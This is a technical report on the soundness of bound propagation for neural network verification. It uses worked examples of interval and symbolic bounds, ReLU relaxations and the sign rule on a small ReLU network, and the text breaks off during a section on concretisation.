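# Soundness of bound propagation for neural networks

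## Networks, input sets and the bounds computed for them

Bound propagation proves facts about a neural network's output over a whole set of inputs at once. A typical set contains one photograph and every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel. The method passes a description of the set through the network one operation at a time, computing a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value and for the output. If the worst value within the output bounds is acceptable, the network behaves acceptably on every input in the set. This inference holds only if the bounds are sound, which means that they contain every value the network can produce on the set.

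Neural network verifiers are programs that carry out such proofs, and most of the leading ones use bound propagation. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining individual predictions with guaranteed accuracy, describes it as a key ingredient of state-of-the-art verification. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with a search over subproblems, won the field's annual competition in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

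### The network

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer applies an affine map z = Wx + b to its input vector x, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. It then applies an activation function to each entry of z. The activation here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result h = ReLU(z) is the input of the next layer. The last layer usually has no activation. Training determines the weights and biases, and a verifier treats them as constants.

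Networks of this form can also express the max-pooling layers found in many image classifiers. These layers take the maximum of several values, and the maximum of two numbers a and b equals ReLU(a − b) + b, as Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) note in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and one output y:

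z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = h1 + h2

It is the first half of an illustration from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the verifier DeepPoly. Their version continues with another hidden layer and ends in two outputs. Real weights are long decimals, and the whole numbers are there only to keep the arithmetic readable. A few inputs give the flavour of it:

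| x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Properties over a set of inputs

In this report, a safety property is a claim that the output satisfies a given inequality for every input in a given set, called the input set. For the small network, one such property is that y ≤ 3 for every x1 and x2 between −1 and 1. For a network that steers a vehicle, the input set could be a range of sensor readings, and the inequality could limit the steering angle.

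Much of the literature concerns the local robustness of image classifiers, which means that small changes to an image should not change its label. Researchers usually define "small" using an l-infinity ball. The l-infinity ball with centre x0 and radius ε contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the corresponding coordinate of x0 by at most ε, so it is a box whose sides all have length 2ε. Singh and colleagues picture it as an image in which every pixel holds an interval instead of a number, so that the ball consists of all the images between a darkest version and a lightest one. The inputs of the small network fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, which is the l-infinity ball of radius 1 around the origin.

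*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) studies another input set, defined by a brightening attack in which each pixel above a threshold may independently brighten by any amount up to full brightness, while the other pixels stay fixed. This set is also a box, but its sides have different lengths, and many have length zero.

A classifier outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin between the correct class and another class is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Robustness requires every margin to be positive everywhere in the input set. For a classifier of the ten digits, this gives nine inequalities.

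Subtracting the upper bound of the rival score from the lower bound of the correct score gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but it can be loose because the two extremes may belong to different inputs. Suppose that the small network, in which h1 ranges from 0 to 2, had two output scores, h1 + 1 for the correct class and h1 for the rival. The margin is 1 on every input, but the correct score can be as low as 1 and the rival as high as 2, so subtracting the bounds gives −1, which does not show that the correct class always scores higher. A better method is to subtract the rival's weights and bias from those of the correct class before computing any bounds, so that the margin becomes the network's single output. In the example, h1 cancels and the bound is exactly 1. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method and counts an image as robust when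 the resulting lower bound is above zero. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that folding the last layer into the property in this way never gives a worse bound than treating the scores separately.

With the margin as the output, robustness holds if the minimum margin over the input set is positive. A verifier can prove this without computing the minimum exactly, because a provable lower bound above zero is enough. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) formulates the verification problem as the search for such a lower bound on a minimum.

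### The reachable set, and why trying inputs does not settle it

The reachable set of a node is the set of all values the node takes over the input set. A property of the output is true exactly when every value in the output's reachable set satisfies the inequality.

For the small network the reachable set of y can be worked out exactly. The sum of two ReLUs, max(0, a) + max(0, b), equals the largest of the four numbers 0, a, b and a + b, because each ReLU contributes either zero or its argument, whichever is larger. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 this gives

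y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

When x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, none of the four entries exceeds 2, so y is at most 2. One of the entries is 0, so y is never negative. At the input (t, 0), y = 2t for t from 0 to 1, so y takes every value from 0 to 2, and it equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. The true output range is therefore [0, 2].

Real networks have too many nodes for this kind of case analysis. Running a network on many inputs can refute a property but can't prove it, because each run gives only one value in the reachable set and an untested input might still violate the property. In the small network, for example, the claim that y never exceeds 1.999 is false, but the inputs that violate it fill only about one four-thousandth of the square. A thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random would all miss them about 78% of the time.

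A directed search does much better than random sampling, and on this network it would find the violation at once. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves. PGD can also miss violations. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight for which 200 steps of PGD, with 10 random restarts, found no change of size 0.1 that altered the label, although an exhaustive search found one that makes the network classify the image as a two.

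Running the network on every input in turn is infeasible for almost any realistic input set. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible images, a number with 237 digits. Gehr and colleagues consider one brightened digit in which 84 pixels may vary, and count more than 10^1154 possible images when pixels are stored as 64-bit numbers.

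### Bound propagation in outline

One exact way to verify a network is to encode the network and the property as a logical formula and give it to a solver. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that solving such formulas is typically NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in the worst case, and that large networks remain hard to handle even with very good solvers. Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed by computing a simpler set that is meant to enclose the reachable set.

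The verifier starts with the bounds that the input set gives for the network's inputs. Each kind of operation, such as an affine map or ReLU, needs its own bounding rule, which turns bounds on the operation's inputs into bounds on its output. The literature calls this rule an abstract transformer. The verifier applies the rules in the order of the network's operations, so the bounds on a layer depend on earlier layers only through the bounds already computed for them. It then compares the bounds on the output with the inequality in the property.

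The simplest version, interval bound propagation, bounds each node with two numbers. Gowal and colleagues describe the input set as a box. As it passes through the layers, the set of values the network actually produces becomes a complicated shape, and after each layer the method draws a new box around that shape. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough for them to recompute the bounds at every step of training.

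A box loses the relationships between nodes. In the small network, z1 and z2 each range over [−2, 2], but they can never both equal 2, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and x1 is at most 1. Two separate intervals do not capture this, so the bounds on everything downstream must allow for a combination that never occurs. More refined versions carry symbolic bounds, usually linear functions of the inputs, which preserve some of these relationships but require more computation.

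These ideas predate their use on neural networks. Interval arithmetic took its modern form with Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* in 1966. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, a general theory of analysing a program over all its inputs by using simplified descriptions of sets of values. Early attempts on neural networks include an abstraction-based method by Pulina and Tacchella from 2010. The current line of work dates from about 2018, when AI2 applied abstract interpretation to convolutional networks, with results on networks of up to 53,000 neurons. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) followed with the verifier DeepZ.

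### Three verdicts

A verifier that runs to completion reports that the property is proved, that it has found a counterexample, or that the result is inconclusive. A counterexample is an input in the input set that violates the property.

All three outcomes occur on the small network. DeepPoly computes bounds of 0 and 3 for y, while the true range is 0 to 2. These bounds prove that y ≤ 3. The claim that y ≤ 1.5 is false, since the input (1, 1) gives y = 2. The claim that y ≤ 2.5 is true, but an upper bound of 3 cannot prove it and there is no counterexample to find, so the result is "unknown". When the bounds fail to prove a property, it may still be true or false, a point that Gehr and colleagues stress for abstract interpretation in general.

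After an "unknown" result, a verifier can compute tighter bounds, or it can split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each separately, as α,β-CROWN does. Some tools instead return "violated" whenever their computed output set extends beyond the permitted set. Liu and colleagues point out that this answer can be wrong, because the network may never produce any of the values in the part outside the permitted set. Here, "violated" always means that the verifier has found an input whose output is not permitted.

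The competition applies the same standard. Each of its problems consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses 150 points. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. Ladner and colleagues explain that when two tools disagree, the answer of the tool that reports a violation counts as correct only if its counterexample is valid. This rule is sensible because a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the output. A tool that reports a proof usually provides no evidence that can be checked so easily. If one of the bounds behind the proof was too narrow and no other tool finds a counterexample, the faulty proof still earns 10 points.

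## What it means for interval bounds to be sound

Let v(x) stand for the value that a node takes when the network runs on the input x, and let X be the input set. Two numbers l and u are sound bounds for the node if

l ≤ v(x) ≤ u for every x in X.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) states this definition for functions in general, so it applies to each node of a network. Because the bounds must hold for every input in X, a single input whose value falls outside [l, u] makes them unsound, even if it misses by a tiny amount. On the square, 0 and 2 are sound bounds for the output y of the small network, but 0 and 1.999 are not, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2.

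Soundness also depends on the input set X. The bounds 0 and 1 for y are unsound on the full square but sound on the smaller square where x1 and x2 lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Bounds that are sound on one set are sound on all its subsets, but may be unsound on a larger set.

Sound bounds can refute a property as well as prove one. If 4 is a sound upper bound for y, then y ≥ 5 is false for every input in the square, so any of those inputs is a counterexample.

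The assurance that l and u are sound has to come from the rules the verifier uses to compute them, because nobody can check every input individually.

### The bounding rules

An affine layer computes each entry of its output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. If the j-th input xj lies between lj and uj, the term wj·xj is smallest at xj = lj when the weight wj is positive and at xj = uj when it is negative. The lower bound on the sum therefore uses lj where wj is positive and uj where it is negative, and the upper bound uses the reverse.

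To write this for a whole layer, split the weight matrix as W = W⁺ − W⁻. Here W⁺ keeps the positive entries of W, W⁻ holds the negative entries with their signs removed, and both have zeros elsewhere. Then

new lower bound = W⁺l − W⁻u + b

new upper bound = W⁺u − W⁻l + b

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, use this form in a framework for running and verifying networks inside the proof assistant Lean. Gowal and colleagues instead describe a box by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2, and compute

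new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The two forms agree in exact arithmetic: because |W| = W⁺ + W⁻, subtracting the new radius from the new centre gives the first formula for the lower bound. The centre form needs two matrix multiplications instead of four, so Gowal and colleagues use it for affine layers and return to lower and upper bounds for activations.

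The absolute value signs are easy to omit in code, and the resulting bounds can be badly wrong. For z2 = x1 − x2 on the square, both inputs have radius 1, so the correct radius for z2 is 1 + 1 = 2. Without the absolute values, the computed radius is 1 − 1 = 0, which would mean that z2 is always zero.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so on the interval [l, u] its smallest value is at l and its largest at u, and the new bounds are max(0, l) and max(0, u). The same endpoint rule works for any activation that never decreases, such as the sigmoid. Boetius and colleagues note that it also applies to addition, minimum and maximum, so it handles max-pooling layers.

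The endpoint rule fails for functions that both fall and rise. The activation SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e^(−x)), falls to about −0.278 near x = −1.28 and rises from there. On the interval [−2, 0], the endpoint rule would return bounds of about −0.238 and 0. These bounds exclude the function's lowest values, but nothing in the output would indicate the error.

Multiplying two intervals endpoint by endpoint is also unsound, but the error can be visible in the result. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of multiplying [−1, 1] by [−3, −2] this way, which produces [3, −2], an interval whose lower end is above its upper end. The correct rule takes the smallest and largest of all four products of endpoints, which gives [−3, 3].

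### When a single rule is sound

A bounding rule F for an operation f maps each box B to a box F(B), and it is sound if f(p) lies in F(B) for every box B and every point p in B. This has to hold for every box because the rule's designer does not know which boxes will come up in a particular network. The endpoint rule for SiLU, for example, is unsound even though it gives correct bounds on [0, 5].

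Both rules above have short proofs. For the affine rule, let p be any point in the box. Each term wj·pj lies between wj·lj and wj·uj, and the sign of wj determines which of these is the lower bound. Summing these inequalities and adding the bias shows that the weighted sum lies between the new lower and upper bounds. For ReLU, l ≤ p ≤ u implies max(0, l) ≤ max(0, p) ≤ max(0, u). Neither proof depends on the rest of the network, so each operation needs to be proved sound only once for all networks that use it.

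Each of these two rules also gives the narrowest sound interval for its operation on a given box. A weighted sum reaches each of its bounds at some corner of the box B, and ReLU reaches its bounds at the endpoints of its input interval, so any narrower interval would exclude a value that the operation takes.

### From single rules to the whole network

Sound rules applied one after another give sound bounds on every node. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) state this for one layer in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, and the result for the whole network follows. The argument is by induction over the nodes in the order the network computes them. It assumes that the starting box contains the input set X, that every rule is sound, and that the verifier computes each node's bounds from the bounds of the nodes that feed into it.

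Take any input x in X and keep it fixed.

- **Start.** The input nodes hold the coordinates of x. These lie within the starting bounds, because the starting box contains X.
- **Step.** Consider a node v that applies the operation f to the values of some earlier nodes, and suppose that for this x each of those values lies within its bounds. Together the values form a point p in the box B that the verifier passes to the rule for f. The rule is sound, so f(p) lies in F(B). But f(p) is the value v(x), and F(B) is the interval [l, u] computed for v, so l ≤ v(x) ≤ u.

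Repeating the step for each node in order shows that the bounds hold at every node up to the output. Since x was an arbitrary input in X, they hold for every input in X. George and colleagues have a machine-checked version of this proof in Lean.

The step uses only the fact that p lies in B, so the proof holds even if B also contains combinations of values that the network never produces. For the same reason, a verifier may widen any interval at any stage. It may also bound a node by two different sound methods and keep the higher lower bound and the lower upper bound, because every reachable value lies in both intervals. It may narrow an interval only for a reason that holds for every input in X.

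Here are the rules applied to the small network:

| Node | Lower bound | Upper bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | −1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| z1 = x1 + x2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | [−2, 2] |
| z2 = x1 − x2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | [−2, 2] |
| h1 = ReLU(z1) | 0 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| h2 = ReLU(z2) | 0 | 2 | [0, 2] |
| y = h1 + h2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 2 = 4 | [0, 2] |

The input (0.5, −0.25) illustrates the induction. Here z1 is 0.25 and z2 is 0.75. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and y is 1. Each value lies within the bounds in its row.

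### The dependency problem

Every interval in the table is exact except the last, whose upper bound of 4 is twice the true maximum. y could equal 4 only if h1 and h2 were both 2, but h1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), and h2 equals 2 only at (1, −1). The addition rule uses only the intervals [0, 2] and [0, 2], which allow the pair (2, 2).

Separate intervals do not record that two nodes depend on the same input, which is called the dependency problem. The simplest case is x + (−x), which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* works out for x between 0 and 1. The true value is always 0, but adding [0, 1] and [−1, 0] gives [−1, 1].

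The interval bounds on the small network would be loose even without its two ReLUs. The output would then be z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which lies between −2 and 2, but intervals give [−4, 4]. Yang and colleagues use the same sums on inputs between 0 and 1 and get [−1, 3], although the exact range is [0, 2].

The centre and radius form makes the loss easy to calculate. Two consecutive affine layers with weights W1 and then W2 are equivalent to a single affine layer with weights W2W1, so the true radius of each output is |W2W1|r. The interval rules give |W2||W1|r instead, because they take absolute values before multiplying the matrices. Contributions that would cancel in the network therefore add up in the bounds. In the example, W2W1 is (2, 0), which gives a radius of 2, while |W2||W1| is (2, 2), which gives 4. Yang and colleagues observe that using the best possible rule at each step often does not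 give the best possible bounds for the whole sequence.

One way to tighten interval bounds is to split the input set, bound each piece separately, and take the smallest interval that covers all the results. This is sound because every input lies in some piece. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with 3x − x for x between −1 and 1. The true range is [−2, 2], but interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. Splitting at zero gives [−3, 1] on the left half and [−1, 3] on the right, so the combined bound is [−3, 3].

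On the small network, halving the range of x2 lowers the upper bound on y from 4 to 3, but halving the range of x1 leaves it at 4, because the half with x1 between 0 and 1 still gives upper bounds of 2 for both h1 and h2. If x2 lies between a and b, then h1 is at most 1 + b and h2 is at most 1 − a, so y is at most 2 + (b − a). Cutting the range of x2 into n equal pieces gives an upper bound of 2 + 2/n, so four pieces are enough to prove that y ≤ 2.5.

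Another remedy is to carry symbolic bounds, which let terms cancel as they do in 2·x1. A third is to change the network. Gowal and colleagues train networks on a loss computed from the interval bounds, and find that the weights adapt until the bounds are tight. For MNIST digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, this lowered the share of test images without a robustness proof from 19.32%, the previous best, to 8.05%. They computed their final figures with an exact solver, so the result reflects the trained networks as well as the bounds. It still suggests that how loose the bounds are depends partly on the network.

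### Sound, tight and complete

Soundness rules out false proofs, but whether a verifier proves anything depends on how tight its bounds are. Minus infinity and plus infinity are sound bounds for any node of any network, but they prove nothing. A verifier that returns "unknown" for every query is also sound.

The table below applies five upper bounds for y to three properties. The first two properties are true and the third is false.

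| Upper bound for y | Sound? | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≤ 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 4 (intervals) | yes | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 3 (DeepPoly) | yes | proved | unknown | unknown |
| 2 (the true maximum) | yes | proved | proved | unknown |
| 1.9 | no | "proved" | "proved" | "proved", but false |

Two of the three verdicts in the last row happen to be true, so an unsound bound does not always produce a false statement. Anyone who compares verifiers by the number of properties they prove would also rank this bound as the best in the table, but a tighter bound is an improvement only if it is still sound.

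A verifier is complete if it proves every property that is true. Interval propagation on its own is not complete, since it cannot prove the true claim y ≤ 2.5 for the small network. Boetius and colleagues give interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the input box as an example of a complete method, but this needs a condition, because the method cannot prove y ≤ 2, which is also true. Any piece that touches the edge x1 = 1 has some width in x2, however small, and its upper bound for y exceeds 2 by that width, so the halving never ends. The method does prove any claim that holds by a positive margin, such as y ≤ 2.01.

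Researchers do not use "sound" and "complete" consistently. Liu and colleagues call a solver sound if a property holds whenever the solver reports that it holds, which is the meaning used here. In the introduction to their survey, they call an algorithm complete if it recognises every property that holds. Their formal definition instead requires that a complete solver never return "unknown" and that it return "violated" only when the property is violated. Boetius and colleagues make correct counterexamples part of soundness, and they require a complete verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample in finite time. Liu and colleagues treat finishing in finite time as a separate property, termination.

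If a tool computes [0, 4] for y and reports that y ≤ 2.5 is violated because 4 exceeds 2.5, it is sound and incomplete by the definitions of Liu and colleagues but unsound by those of Boetius and colleagues. A claim that a verifier is "sound" may therefore cover only its proofs, or its counterexamples as well.

### Sampled bounds, and bounds that hold for most inputs

Running the network on many inputs and recording a node's smallest and largest values gives an interval that always lies inside the node's true range. This interval is sound only if the sample includes inputs that attain both extremes. The output y reaches its maximum of 2 only on the edge x1 = 1, and a uniformly random point of the square lies on that edge with probability zero. The largest sampled value is therefore almost certainly below 2, however many inputs are drawn.

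Widening a sampled range by a safety margin guarantees sound bounds only if a proof connects the margin to the distance between samples. The small network has such a proof. If each input moves by at most d, each of the four entries in the formula y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1) changes by at most 2d, so y also changes by at most 2d. A grid of 21 by 21 inputs with spacing 0.1 puts every point of the square within 0.05 of a grid point in each coordinate. The largest value on the grid is 2, so 2 + 2·0.05 = 2.1 is a sound upper bound, and it is tighter than the interval bound. For an input of 784 pixels, a grid with 21 values per pixel would need 21^784 runs of the network.

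Bounds that hold for 99.9% of inputs are unsound for the same reason. On the small network, the upper bound 1.996 is correct on about 99.9% of the square but fails near the edge x1 = 1. Such a bound may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random, but local robustness usually concerns an adversary who chooses the input, and who would quickly find the edge with a gradient search.

A statement about a percentage of inputs can have a sound proof. One example is "y exceeds 1.996 on at most 0.2% of the square", which is a different property from y ≤ 1.996. Boetius and colleagues prove properties of this kind by computing bounds that are certain to contain a given probability. They distinguish their method from "probably sound" algorithms, whose proofs are valid only with a preset probability. That preset probability is the chance that the algorithm's answer is correct, whereas the 99.9% above is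 a share of the inputs.

### Sound bounds for the wrong input set

The induction starts from a box that contains the input set. If the box was built for a different set from the one in the claim, the final statement can be false even if every rule is sound.

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around an image with a pixel at 0.05 includes inputs where that pixel is negative, which are not images. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) therefore defines robustness over the allowed perturbations that also stay within the valid range. This clips the pixel's interval from [−0.05, 0.15] to [0, 0.15]. The clipped ball is still a box, so the interval rules apply without change.

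Bounds computed for the whole ball are also sound for the clipped ball, which is a subset, although they may be looser. Bounds computed for the clipped ball may not be sound for the whole ball. Suppose the small network's inputs were pixel values, so that only the part of the square with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 was valid. On that part, intervals give z1 in [0, 2], z2 in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 3], which proves that y ≤ 3 there. The lower bound of 0 for z1 is correct on that part but wrong on the full square, where z1 goes down to −2. A robustness proof that uses clipping therefore applies to valid images but does not establish robustness on the full ball.

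Clipping can help substantially. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) computes provable lower bounds on the smallest change that alters an image's label, and taking the pixel range into account raises them by 20% on average. According to *Mind the box* (2021), clipping matters most for l1 balls, which limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes. That paper uses an l1 radius of 12, whereas 8/255 is standard for l-infinity balls. A radius of 12 lets any single pixel move across its whole range, so the smallest box around the clipped l1 ball contains every possible image. Interval bounds that start from this box are sound, but they could prove robustness only for a network that gives every image the same label.

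A mistake in scaling is more dangerous, because it usually makes the set too small. Many image classifiers first normalise each pixel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation s, so a change of ε in the pixel becomes a change of ε/s in the normalised value. Programs for MNIST commonly use s = 0.3081, so a radius of 0.1 in pixel units becomes about 0.325 after normalisation. If the user gives the verifier the normalised image but leaves the radius at 0.1, the proof covers pixel changes of only about 0.031.

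Failing to rescale the radius leads to a false proof for the small network. Suppose its inputs are normalised pixels with m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, and the claim covers all pixel values within 0.25 of 0.5. After normalisation, these values fill the square [−1, 1]². With the radius left at 0.25, the verifier starts from [−0.25, 0.25] for both inputs, computes bounds of [−0.5, 0.5] for z1 and z2, and concludes that y ≤ 1. But setting both pixels to 0.75, which the claim allows, gives x1 = x2 = 1 and y = 2.

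Checking the bounding rules would not reveal this error, because the bounds are correct for the set that the verifier received. George and colleagues list mismatched preprocessing among the ordinary bugs that change which property a verifier checks while everything appears to work. Gowal and colleagues state in a footnote to their results that ε refers to images scaled between 0 and 1. Without such a note, a reader cannot tell what a published radius means. It is safer to make the normalisation the first layer of the network that the verifier analyses. Normalisation is an affine map with weights 1/s and biases −m/s, so the user can state the input set in pixel units and the affine rule rescales the radius.

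## What it means for symbolic bounds to be sound

Symbolic bounds enclose each node between two functions of the network's input, usually linear ones, instead of two numbers. Let v(x) again be the value of a node on the input x, and let X be the input set. Two functions L and U are sound symbolic bounds for the node if

L(x) ≤ v(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in X.

Paulsen and Wang use this definition in NeuroDiff. It requires the node's value to lie between L and U at each input, which is stronger than requiring only that the smallest value of L and the largest value of U enclose the node's range.

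For example, take the bounds L(x) = 0 and U(x) = 2·x1 on the output y of the small network. Over the square, U is at most 2, which is the true maximum of y, so 0 and 2 are sound concrete bounds. But U is not a sound symbolic bound, because at the input (0, 1) it gives 0 while y is 1. This error matters when a later node's bound is computed from U instead of the number 2. Suppose the network had another node, w = y − 2·x1, connected to both y and the input x1. Replacing y by U gives w ≤ 2·x1 − 2·x1 = 0, but at (−1, 0) the network computes y = 0 and w = 2.

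To compare symbolic bounds with a property, a verifier must turn them into numbers by minimising L and maximising U over the input set X, a step called concretisation. If U is sound and its maximum over X is u, then v(x) ≤ U(x) ≤ u for every x in X, so sound symbolic bounds give sound concrete bounds. The function 2·x1 shows that the converse fails. Interval bounds are the special case in which L and U are constants.

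### Two lines around a ReLU

Affine nodes need no approximation. For z1 = x1 + x2, both L and U are x1 + x2. Boetius and colleagues note in *Verified SHAP* that linear bounds add no error across any number of consecutive linear functions, so without the ReLUs, both bounds on the small network's output would be exactly 2·x1.

A ReLU bends at zero, so no single linear function matches it on both sides. The verifier therefore uses a relaxation, a pair of simple functions, usually straight lines, that enclose the activation over a stated interval. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018), which introduced the method CROWN, requires the lower line to lie on or below the activation, and the upper line on or above it, at every point of [l, u]. The verifier must first compute l and u, which are concrete bounds on the activation's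 input z.

If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z on the whole interval, and both lines can be z. If u ≤ 0, both lines can be 0. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable.

The upper line for an unstable ReLU joins the graph's two endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u):

upper line = u(z − l)/(u − l)

For z between l and 0, ReLU(z) is 0 and the line through (l, 0) and (u, u) is at least 0, because z ≥ l. For z between 0 and u, ReLU(z) is z, and the line exceeds z by (−l)(u − z)/(u − l). Every factor here is at least zero, so the line is never below z. Steeper lines through (l, 0) are also sound, but looser.

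The lower line passes through the origin:

lower line = a·z, for any slope a from 0 to 1

When z is positive, a·z ≤ z because a is at most 1. When z is negative, a·z ≤ 0 because a is at least 0. Slopes outside this range are unsound. For example, a = 1.5 gives 1.5 at z = 1, where ReLU is 1, and a = −0.5 gives 0.5 at z = −1, where ReLU is 0. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) gives −1 to 1 as the corresponding range of sound slopes for the absolute value |z|.

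The proof for the lower line did not use l or u, so that line is valid for every real z. The upper line is valid only between l and u. It drops below the ReLU outside that interval, so wrong values of l or u can make it unsound.

In the small network, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2]. The upper lines are therefore 0.5·z1 + 1 for h1 and 0.5·z2 + 1 for h2, and the lower lines are a·z1 and a·z2.

The lower lines 0 and z together would approximate the ReLU more closely than either alone. Singh and colleagues allow only one in DeepPoly, because a second lower line could make the number of constraints unmanageably large as the analysis moves through the layers. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) explains that keeping exactly two lines per activation lets modern verifiers use a specialised propagation procedure instead of a general linear programming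 solver.

DeepPoly chooses between the slopes 0 and 1 by comparing the areas enclosed by the two lines. The area is u(u − l)/2 with slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with slope 1, so slope 0 gives the smaller area when u < −l. CROWN uses the same rule except in a tie (u = −l), where DeepPoly takes slope 0 and CROWN takes slope 1. Both ReLUs of the small network are ties.

### Backward substitution and the sign rule

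The relaxations bound each ReLU in terms of its own input. To bound the output in terms of x1 and x2, the verifier works back from the output through the layers, replacing each node with an expression in earlier nodes. CROWN (November 2018) and DeepPoly (January 2019) introduced this procedure in its present form.

Suppose the verifier wants an upper bound on a node v. At each stage it holds an expression

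e = c0 + c1·n1 + … + ck·nk

in earlier nodes n1 to nk, and v(x) ≤ e(x) for every x in X when those nodes take the values the network gives them on x. At the start e is v itself, so the inequality holds. The verifier then replaces every node ni in e by one of that node's own bounds, Li or Ui, and the sign of the coefficient decides which:

- If ci is positive, ni ≤ Ui implies ci·ni ≤ ci·Ui, so the upper bound is the right replacement.
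- If ci is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality. Then ni ≥ Li implies ci·ni ≤ ci·Li, so the lower bound is the right replacement.

Either way, e does not decrease at any input, so v(x) ≤ e(x) still holds. For a lower bound on v, the two choices are swapped. The process ends when e contains only the network's inputs, and e is then a sound symbolic bound. This sign rule is the core of the theorem that Zhang and colleagues prove for networks of any depth.

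For y on the small network, both coefficients are +1, so the verifier uses both upper lines:

y = h1 + h2

≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)

= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2

= x1 + 2

Since x1 is at most 1, y ≤ 3. This improves on the interval bound of 4 because x2 cancels, which cannot happen with intervals. The true maximum is 2, and the remaining gap comes from the relaxation. At (1, 1), for instance, z2 and h2 are both 0, but the upper line for h2 equals 1. For the lower bound, the verifier uses the lower lines with slope 0, which gives y ≥ 0.

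A deeper network needs one backward pass for every hidden layer, since each relaxation depends on the l and u of its ReLU. Zhang and colleagues say the total running time is proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons each. They report computing bounds for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Many tools save time by computing interval bounds first, then running backward passes only where a ReLU may be unstable.

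Keeping bounds sound takes extra care when a network's paths split and rejoin. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a verifier that substitutes for a node only after collecting the coefficients from every later node that uses it. The verifier also adds each constant term only once where paths merge. Counting a negative constant twice could push an upper bound below the true value, whereas counting a positive one twice would only loosen the bound.

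### What happens when the sign is wrong

The sum h1 + h2 has no negative coefficients, so a verifier that ignored the sign rule and always used upper lines for upper bounds would still get y ≤ 3. The difference h1 − h2, which also appears in the full DeepPoly example, exposes the error. Using the upper line for both nodes gives

h1 − h2 "≤" (0.5·z1 + 1) − (0.5·z2 + 1)

= 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2)

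= x2

The largest value of x2 is 1, so this verifier would report that h1 − h2 never exceeds 1. At (1, 1), however, h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, so the difference is 2. The verifier would therefore give a false proof of h1 − h2 ≤ c for any c with 1 ≤ c < 2, such as c = 1.5.

Both lines in this calculation are sound relaxations. The mistake is that subtracting an upper bound on h2 subtracts too much. With the lower line at slope 0, the correct calculation is

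h1 − h2 ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) − 0 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

which is at most 2, the true maximum.

### Concretisation over a ball

Once the bound is a linear function c·x + d of the inputs, its maximum over the input set has a formula. For an l-infinity ball with centre x0 and radius ε, the formula is the interval rule for affine layers in its centre and radius form:
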